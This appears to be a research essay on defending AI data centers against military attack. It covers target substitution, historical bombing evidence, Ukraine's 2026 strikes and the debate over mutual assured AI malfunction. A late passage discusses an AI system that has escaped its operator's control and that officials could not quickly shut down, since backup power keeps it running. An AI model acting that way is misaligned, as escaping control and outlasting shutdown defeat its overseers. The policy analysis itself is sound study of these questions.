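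### An attacker with several weapons

Protecting the first target saves more against an attacker that can strike more targets. If the attacker can strike two of the three, it picks the first two, for an expected loss of 162. If the defender cuts the chance of a successful strike on the first to 50 percent, the attacker strikes the other two instead, for an expected loss of 126, so the protection saves 36. If the attacker can strike all three, the protection saves the full 40 because the attacker has no unused target to switch to.

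This assumes that the list of targets is fixed. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) finds that an attacker with more resources may respond to a well-equipped defender by looking for new targets instead of putting everything into the contested ones. A country at war with such an enemy should expect attacks on targets it had not thought to protect.

The same reasoning applies inside a single site. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) starts from a "weakest-link" game, in which the defender has to commit more resources than the attacker at every point to keep the system safe. A data center is similar because it needs chips, power, cooling and fiber at once. If burial cuts the chance of destroying the chips to 10 percent but the power supply is still 90 percent likely to fail under attack, the site is well protected against an enemy that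 wants to destroy the chips, but one that only wants to stop the site still has a 90 percent chance of success.

### Separate owners and many targets

When companies protect their sites separately, their spending may mainly divert the attacker from one company's site to another's. Bier calls this a "security race". If one owner builds a wall, a neighbor's site becomes more attractive to the attacker, so the neighbor builds one too. Both pay for walls, but the attacker may be no less likely to strike one of them.

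A company may spend too little on backups that would spare its customers a long outage, because the customers bear part of the damage. The same company may also spend too much on visible defenses that mostly move the danger elsewhere. Transformers that several companies share don't move the danger, because they help whichever site the enemy hits.

Insurance could also help, but only where owners can buy cover for war damage. An insurer that covers many sites pays whichever one is hit, so it gains little from protection that only diverts an attack from one of them to another. It would prefer measures that reduce the total loss.

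Rules that apply only above a certain size can similarly shift attacks to targets just below it. Bier imagines a technology that protects buildings of more than 100 stories, after which terrorists attack those with 99. If a government required strong protection only at campuses above one gigawatt, an enemy could choose one just under that size. The rule would still be useful if most of the unprotected campuses were much smaller.

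As similar targets multiply, an attacker becomes less likely to pick any particular one, but the cost of protecting it stays the same. Bier finds that when there are enough of them, the government's best policy is to protect none of them and spend its money on the few targets that stand out. Schneier (2008) recommends a paper on terrorism with a similar conclusion, that protection makes sense only if the government can cover a whole class of targets and losing one of them would do very great harm.

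Leading-edge chip fabs fit that description better than ordinary cloud data centers because they are few and slow to replace. The largest AI campuses fall in between, but protecting all of them will become harder if companies keep building more.

### What a rival might turn to instead

A rival that can't easily destroy a protected AI data center can slow its owner down in many other ways. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model how countries compete for AI capability and list AI chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as things they might try to take from one another. They add that a rival could use cyberattacks, interfere with supply chains or encourage local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects they need. Their model has no numbers, so it can't predict which of these a rival would choose.

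| Alternative | Drawback for the attacker | Who else it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The owner may restore it much sooner than it could replace chips | Homes and hospitals on the same grid |
| Chip fabs | Existing data centers keep running | Chip buyers around the world |
| Fiber links | Data can often take another route | Everyone else who uses the cables |
| Unprotected sites in the same country | They are usually less valuable | Their owners and customers |
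| Sites in allied countries | Another state may join the war | Civilians in that country |
| Cyberattack | It takes preparation and may fail | Other users of the same software |
| Insiders | Recruiting them is slow, and they may be caught | Honest employees, who face more suspicion |

The power supply is probably the most important of these, because every site needs it and it is hard to protect completely. OSW's *Data centres in Russia* (2026) reports that the October strikes on Yandex also damaged power supply systems. Yandex's buildings had little protection, so this damage doesn't show that protecting buildings leads an attacker to target the power supply instead.

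Dispersal makes each site a less valuable target, but it can make the fiber between sites a more valuable one, especially if the sites train one model together. An owner can counter this with extra fiber routes and a training method that tolerates interruptions.

### When the shift helps and when it harms others

Protection helps the defender if the attacker switches to an attack that does less damage. If protected halls led an enemy to cut a gigawatt campus's power for a month instead of destroying the campus, the owner would lose about $1.1 billion in revenue at the price in OpenAI's contract with Oracle. Losing the campus would cost about $47 billion. The owner would be far better off even if the attack on the power supply were certain to succeed, provided the enemy didn't cut the power again every month.

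Delay can be useful in itself. A cyberattack may take months to prepare, which gives the defender time to discover it. Losing a chip fab would also take longer to have an effect than losing a data center campus, though it could eventually do more harm.

Some alternative targets are also riskier for the attacker. Striking a data center in an allied country could bring that country into the war, and a cautious attacker may decide the gain isn't worth the risk. If it strikes anyway, the war widens, so pushing an attacker toward riskier targets doesn't always help the defender.

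Protecting a data center can leave civilians worse off even when it benefits the owner. If a campus shares its substation with a town, an attack on the substation that costs the company a month's revenue could also leave thousands of homes without heat. The company has little reason to take that harm into account. A government could require large campuses to have separate grid connections, so that an attack on a campus's power supply is less likely to black out its neighbors. It could also reserve some repair crews and spare equipment for hospitals and water plants.

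Moving a site to a remote area reduces the danger to civilians but costs more. Moving it abroad shifts the danger to another country's civilians, who may have had no say in the decision.

### Airport metal detectors and embassy walls

The best statistical evidence of target substitution comes from research on terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how several types of attack, analyzed together, each changed after governments introduced a new policy.

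After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger embassies led terrorists to seize buildings and hold the people inside less often, but to carry out more assassinations in the long run. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that the victims included officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds.

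Airport metal detectors may have changed the type of attack terrorists chose without reducing the total number of attacks. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after American airports installed the detectors in 1973. But according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders then found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, had replaced hijackings one for one.

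But counting attacks doesn't measure the harm they do. A hijacking may endanger hundreds of passengers, while a kidnapping may involve one victim, so the detectors could have made people safer even if the number of attacks stayed the same. An increase in assassinations could have had the opposite effect. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so protection against one can reduce both.

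When some targets are protected, a state at war may shift its attacks to other targets less than a terrorist group does. A small group that gives up a hijacking has people free for a kidnapping, but a state with hundreds of drones may already be attacking both protected and unprotected targets. The evidence from terrorism probably applies better to a limited sabotage campaign than to open war, because in such a campaign a rival state risks only a few operations and chooses each one carefully.

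### German industry in the Second World War

Allied bombing of Germany is a better test of how a powerful state responds to protection. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined several hundred German plants, cities and areas, and questioned most of the surviving German leaders.

Dispersal protected some industries very well. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. An American raid in August 1943 cut their output to 35 percent of its earlier level by September. In a second raid in October, the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not return for four months. Air defense thus gave Germany time to disperse the industry, redesign equipment and draw on its stocks, and production had fully recovered by the autumn of 1944.

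Germany also divided its aircraft production among many small sites. This reduced output at first, but the air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Dispersal was only one reason for the increase, because the industry also had spare capacity, its machine tools survived better than its buildings, and a new organization ran production more efficiently.

Concrete also protected Germany's submarine pens. Bombs failed to break their 12-foot (3.7-meter) roofs, and the Allies later turned to the yards where Germany built its submarines. That fits the model, but the survey doesn't say the roofs caused the change. The early attacks on the yards also achieved little.

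Germany's synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to disperse easily, and Germany had not finished moving them underground when the war ended. Heavy attacks cut their output from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 tons by September 1944. The largest plant, Leuna, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The Allies still attacked it 22 times, because they had no equally valuable target that was easier to hit, and kept its average output at 9 percent of capacity.

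The Allies also attacked railways and canals, which the survey calls the "decisive blow" against the German economy. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Dispersing factories may have made the railways more important, since parts had to travel between sites. A network of AI data centers would depend on its fiber links in a similar way, though data is easier to reroute than freight.

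Protection doesn't seem to have been the main reason the Allies changed targets. The survey connects the attacks on transport with the invasion of France and the advance of the Allied armies. It says the Allies turned to oil because the German air force was too weak to keep bombers from reaching the plants. The dispersal of the aircraft industry may have made other targets look better, but the Allies had strong reasons to attack oil and railways anyway.

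Allied planners also made a mistake that the simple model rules out. They largely left Germany's power grid alone, partly because they believed that operators could replace lost electricity from other areas, but the survey found that the grid was close to its limits. An attacker chooses targets according to what it believes, so a target can escape attack for years because the enemy misjudges it, though a defender can't safely rely on that.

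### From refineries to warehouses and data centers

The list of targets can grow during a war, as it has in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia attacked Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine responded by striking Russian oil refineries, which caused a severe fuel shortage. Ukraine also hit large warehouses belonging to the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon, and then struck data centers in October 2026.

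Better defenses at the refineries could have caused this by driving Ukraine to look for easier targets. ABC News describes data centers as even softer targets than refineries and warehouses, because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do them lasting damage. Most refineries within Ukraine's reach also had air defenses by then, though unreliable ones.

However, the October attacks don't look like a switch to data centers, because Ukraine kept striking other targets. On the night it attacked the second Yandex site, drones also reportedly hit a refinery in the far north and a plant that makes fuel for cruise missiles (Zoria, 2026, *More than 500 drones by Moscow’s count*). Two weeks later, on the same night, Ukraine attacked both one of the Russian tax service's two key data centers and a chemical plant that supplies makers of explosives (Zoria, 2026, *Russia’s tax service runs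 on two key data centers*). An attacker that can launch hundreds of drones in one night can attack data centers without giving up strikes on refineries.

Retaliation explains the timing of Ukraine's strikes better than the data centers' vulnerability does. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers since mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), and the first strike on Yandex came about three weeks later. Zelensky and the Council on Foreign Relations both described Ukraine's strikes as retaliation. Data centers had been easy targets for years, so vulnerability alone can't explain why Ukraine waited until October, though it probably helped Ukraine decide how to respond once Russia had struck first.

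The evidence that attackers switch targets would be stronger if attacks on well-defended refineries fell while attacks on poorly defended ones or on data centers rose. Analysts would also have to rule out other causes, such as attacks stopping because a refinery no longer worked. The evidence from Ukraine's substations comes closer to this standard, because Russian forces reportedly shifted from transformers protected by concrete to unprotected ones, and later to the exposed equipment nearby.

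## Whether protection makes a standoff safer or more dangerous

Protection could calm a rivalry by making an attack pointless, or worsen it by convincing a rival that the owner is preparing to dominate. Strategists disagree about this partly because they disagree about what advanced AI will do. If it mainly makes a country richer, shielding a data center is no more threatening than shielding a refinery. But if the first country with superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) could dominate all the others, those countries would want to be able to stop it by force, and protection would make that harder.

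### The case for leaving AI projects vulnerable

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which assumes that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for sole control of superintelligence. A state would start with mild measures, such as covertly spoiling a training run, and could escalate to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. If every state expects this, none can gain much by racing ahead.

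Hardened data centers would weaken that threat. The authors therefore consider fortification unwise and want states to agree not to pursue it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. The treaty's supporters feared that a country with good defenses might strike first, expecting to stop the few missiles its enemy had left.

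In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff its name recalls. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous, so the threat can work even if the victim could never prove who disabled the project. Their main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

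Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state has to divert resources from research to harden its AI projects. If it does so while rejecting talks and ignoring milder sabotage, they write, rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider going further. This argument applies to a state that has already ignored several warnings, not to all protection, such as mesh that a company puts over its chillers because it fears drones.

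The ABM comparison also supports MAIM less than it seems to. The treaty limited missile defenses, but it let both countries put more concrete around their missile silos, and it let the United States choose a missile field as its one defended area. Silos that could survive an attack made striking first less attractive. A data center resembles a silo if it runs systems that a country needs to defend itself, but it is more like a nationwide missile shield if it is training an AI that could disarm everyone else.

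### The case for protection

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat behind MAIM is convincing. Anyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and no single step clearly calls for a strike. A state may also misjudge how capable its rival's AI is. Even if it attacks at the right time, the rival could rebuild or move the training elsewhere, perhaps to concealed, dispersed or hardened sites.

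Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and hide how far they had advanced. Part of this is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. They call the alternative a "risky strategy," but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed red lines. A reply posted under their essay instead defends having states keep their computing concentrated, disclose how much they have and leave it unhardened.

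Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, not on a constant threat to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, conceal, harden and actively defend its own. He and two colleagues warned earlier that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

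Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains complete control. If one did jump ahead, its rivals would have the strongest reason to break their pledges just when those pledges mattered most. Two parts of the plan also conflict, because a country can't easily reassure a rival about computing that it is hiding. Dispersal and hardening don't have that problem if the owner does them openly.

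Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that it can keep advancing, and to develop ways to counter new weapons that rivals build with AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. Their reasoning resembles Cold War planning, in which a nuclear force that could ride out an attack didn't have to fire at the first warning, so leaders had time to check for false alarms.

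The Rideout strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. This requires the AI industry to survive, but not any particular building. Stockpiled electrical transformers, separate power supplies and spare capacity at other sites would serve that goal at least as well as one impregnable campus, and would look less like a fortress for a secret project. But these measures won't reassure a rival who wants the industry to be easy to stop.

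Some kind of deterrence has broad support. More than 20 leaders and experts consulted by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI assets as their top priority. That ranking doesn't settle whether the strategy should rely on physical protection, threats or agreements.

### How likely MAIM is, and how much strikes could achieve

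Oscar Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he assumes that the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give

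0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

Protection would mainly affect the last two numbers. If it cut each to 40 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and he treats them as largely independent, but they show that MAIM could fail even if most of its assumptions would probably hold.

Mazarr doubts that either power could do enough damage without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. A short delay might require fewer strikes. The three largest data centers have about a fifth of the computing power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, so a few dozen strikes might destroy most of the computing power at those sites. But even a few dozen strikes on a nuclear power's territory would be an enormous risk.

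The delay might also be short. Suppose computing doubles every ten months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves new construction on schedule. After *t* months, the country would have

computing = 2^(*t*/10) − 0.9

where 1 is the amount it had before the attack. It would be back at 1 after about nine months. A project that needed four times the original amount would be ready after 23 months instead of 20, a delay of only three months. Destroying the fabs that supply new chips, or attacking new data centers as they opened, would cause a much longer delay but require a longer and wider war.

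American analysts now discuss such strikes openly. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) covers remarks by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former Obama administration official. Stokes is more cautious than the headline and wants US agencies to work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project. According to quotes reposted by the forum user Hotznplotzn, he also said that conventional weapons could destroy data centers but that using them "would cross a major threshold" between the two countries. Stokes and Mazarr may both be right, since bombing one data center is far easier than stopping a country's AI program.

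### Strikes before a site is finished

A rival that sees a bunker under construction may decide to attack while it still can. Suppose the rival thinks there is a chance *q* that the project will become a grave threat, which would mean a loss of 100 for the rival. An attack would mean a loss of 20, mostly through retaliation, and has an 80 percent chance of success while the site is exposed. The rival's expected loss from attacking now is therefore 20 + 20*q*, because the attack has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop the threat.

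Suppose a rival thinks a data center will become a threat with probability *q*. The threat would cause the rival a loss of 100. An attack would cause it a loss of 20 and have an 80 percent chance of preventing the threat. If the data center will stay exposed, the rival can wait and attack only if the threat appears, for an expected loss of 40*q*. Attacking early has an expected loss of 20 + 20*q*, so waiting is better unless the rival is certain of the threat. If burial will cut the chance of a successful attack to 10 percent, a later attack would no longer be worthwhile, and waiting has an expected loss of 100*q*. Attacking before the burial is then better if *q* is above 25 percent.

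| Chance of success after construction | Rival attacks early if an attack costs it 20 | Rival attacks early if an attack costs it 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no protection) | Never | Never |
| 50% (some hardening) | If *q* is above 40% | If *q* is above 75% |
| 10% (deep burial) | If *q* is above 25% | If *q* is above 75% |

In this example, burial gives the rival a new reason to attack early, though that reason is much weaker if the rival would lose more by attacking. The rival also has to notice the construction and judge when it will end. An early attack would do less damage if the owner waited to install the chips.

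Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, both before they began operating. These attacks show that states sometimes strike unfinished projects, but neither reactor was deep underground, so the prospect of burial can't explain why Israel struck when it did. An early strike can also backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons in secret and with more determination.

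Iran's Fordow plant is a closer comparison. Western leaders revealed it in 2009, while Iran was still building it inside a mountain. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, later warned that Iran's program was approaching a "zone of immunity," in which an Israeli attack would achieve little. This was the same reasoning as in the example, but it did not persuade Israel to attack at the time. The United States bombed Fordow in 2025, more than 13 years after enrichment began there. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first bomb test in 1964, but decided against it.

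Data centers provide little evidence on whether building protection prompts an early attack. Ukraine hit a reportedly unfinished Sberbank site in Balakovo, but it was already attacking Russian data centers that were in use. Iran has threatened the Stargate cluster in the UAE, which was under construction, but there is no sign that new protection was the reason. The best evidence would be records of how governments discussed such targets. If officials repeatedly argued for attacking before a roof or tunnel was complete, the danger would be real even if their leaders usually refused.

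Protection that can be installed quickly leaves a rival little time to strike before it is in place. Workers can put up mesh or bring in spare transformers within weeks or months, while building a deep underground site takes years. An owner worried about an early strike should therefore prefer the faster measures.

### Fear in a crisis

Mazarr's argument is strongest when two countries are close to war and both rely on AI to plan operations and defend their networks. If all their data centers are exposed, each gains by striking first, and each knows that the other does too. Protection reduces that gain, which makes waiting less risky for leaders.

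MAIM is mainly about a slower danger, in which one country gains so much from AI over months or years that its rivals can never catch up. Protection may make that danger worse by removing a means of stopping the leader. Both effects can occur at once, and they apply to different computing facilities. A government could protect the small sites that run its existing military AI while leaving the largest training campuses mostly exposed. That would resemble hardening missile silos without building a missile shield. However, the same chips can often both train and run AI, and a rival might not trust that the protected sites are only running it.

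Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. James Fearon thinks even a country with a huge lead in AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival could use decoys, isolated networks and other countermeasures (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). But Karl Mueller warns in the same publication that fear of such an attack could still provoke a preventive strike. He considers three ways to avert strikes: hardening, concealment and resilience; threats of punishment; and incentives such as sharing technology.

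How much a rival should infer from hardening depends on who else does it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a project is a bid for dominance. If 80 percent of such bidders would harden their sites but only 20 percent of ordinary owners would, seeing a hardened site raises that chance to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 percent

If 60 percent of ordinary owners harden their sites, seeing a hardened site raises that probability only to about 13 percent. The attacks of 2026 probably made hardening less alarming in this way, by giving every owner an innocent motive for it. The inference would still be strong for a deep tunnel in a country that faced no obvious threat.

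Exercises could test whether burying a site makes the other side more willing to strike it. RAND summarizes six runs of a scenario from *Infinite Potential* in which participants advise an American president after learning that China has started a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. Organizers could repeat it with a buried Chinese site for some groups and an exposed one for others. The exercise would also need Chinese participants, because the two governments may interpret the same tunnel differently.

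Protection may also block the mildest attacks first. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into AI projects and stop them without explosives. He also suggests they should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. By contrast, he advises those who would rather see the United States race ahead to harden data centers in advance, invest in training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Weak cybersecurity is a dangerous way to keep a standoff mild, however, because networks left open to one careful rival are also open to thieves.

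The owner's own government may also want to stop an AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. One reason is backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The generators that help a site survive an attack would also keep a rogue system running. A legally authorized shutdown switch would let officials stop the system at a known site without removing the generators, but it would give attackers another target.

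### Commercial sites and military programs

A hardened commercial data center looks much like a military one from outside. Both need the same chips, cooling and power, and a company may rent the same servers to a bank and an air force. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues' collection, conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would have to look so closely at a country's businesses and armed forces that few governments would agree to inspections.

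NIPP, an American defense think tank, similarly objects that arms control has usually worked by counting weapons and setting a limit, but AI is a general technology with thousands of uses. A limit on the number of hardened sites would be easier to check than a limit on AI itself, but it would have the same weakness, because a cloud company afraid of drones and a government seeking dominance may build similar walls.

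Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize instead of trying to limit all AI. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that requires military systems to use distinct hardware, verifiable markings or particular safety rules. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and large markets. A similar public standard could cover the protection of commercial data centers. A rival would then have less reason to worry about a site that met the standard and more reason to question one that went far beyond it.

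No such system exists for AI, so nobody knows whether states would trust it. A trial would have to show that inspectors could tell civilian sites from military ones without learning trade or military secrets, and that owners could not change a site's purpose soon after the inspectors left.

### Burial and satellite monitoring

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that MAIM requires rivals to follow each other's progress closely. An agreement to slow AI development would require the same. Satellites can help with both, but they can't show what a building's chips are doing, even when the building is in plain view.

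Burying a large site wouldn't hide its power lines, waste heat or excavated rock, but monitors could no longer tell how many halls were in use or whether the owner was adding chips. Infrared images of warm water could give a rough estimate of total power, but nobody has published a test of their accuracy at a buried data center.

Small sites are harder to monitor. A 20-megawatt data center in an old mine might look like any other industrial electricity user, and 50 of them would add up to a gigawatt. New training methods send so little data between sites that an owner might be able to use them together. Dispersal could therefore hinder monitoring more than burial, especially if each site were also underground.

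Fordow shows that inspectors can monitor a buried site if its owner lets them in. They visited the plant regularly for years, and in 2023 they found traces of uranium there enriched to almost 84 percent, close to the level used in weapons, which satellites could not have detected. Inspectors have not returned since the 2025 attack, so the plant's burial matters much more now than it did when the owner cooperated.

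An AI agreement could include similar visits. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest data center inspections that use AI, along with chips whose location can be verified. An agreement could also adopt the ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment that interfered with satellite monitoring. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos under construction, and the United States made the shelters smaller. States could allow underground data centers under a similar rule by requiring advance notice of construction, a limited number of entrances, and inspections before the owner installs any chips.

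Delaney regards verification as essential to keeping any standoff stable, because a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first. To test how much harder an agreement is to verify when data centers are underground, one team could run a small buried data center while another estimates its power, number of chips and type of work, first from satellite images and then with inspections.

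### Small exposed states and nuclear powers

The UAE faces a quite different version of this problem from the United States because it has no nuclear weapons and lies within easy range of Iranian drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as a way to hurt their rivals, and a host country can be harmed in a dispute that mainly involves its partner. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect new data center hubs to change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

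Protecting data centers in a country like the UAE seems more likely to help than to provoke an attack. Iran struck data centers there that had almost no physical protection, so vulnerability didn't keep them safe. Iran also has no need to fear that the UAE will dominate the world with AI. It apparently wanted to punish the United States and its partners, which it could do whether a data center was finished or not. The redesign of the UAE's large AI project is therefore unlikely to cause an early attack by itself. That could change if an American company moved its most advanced training there.

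Openly attacking a nuclear power's AI campuses would be much more dangerous than attacking campuses in the Gulf, because a nuclear power can threaten far worse retaliation. Delaney adds that China apparently could not carry out a long-range missile strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. American leaders might think a nuclear attack had begun. That danger already discourages missile attacks, so deep burial would add less deterrence than it would in the Gulf.

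A nuclear threat is less convincing against covert attacks, such as a cyberattack, a bribed employee or a drone from a parked truck, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Kreps and colleagues note in their introduction that such uncertainty weakens deterrence by retaliation. Guards, good cybersecurity, mesh and spare equipment help most against these attacks and are also the least alarming forms of protection. A rival could still object that better security leaves it fewer mild ways to stop a dangerous project.

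Some nuclear powers may also be more willing than others to take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. China could expect to catch up and might wait. The threat of retaliation by a nuclear power did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from repeatedly striking data centers inside Russia in October 2026, but the two countries had already been at war for years. No country has tested whether nuclear weapons would prevent such a strike in peacetime.
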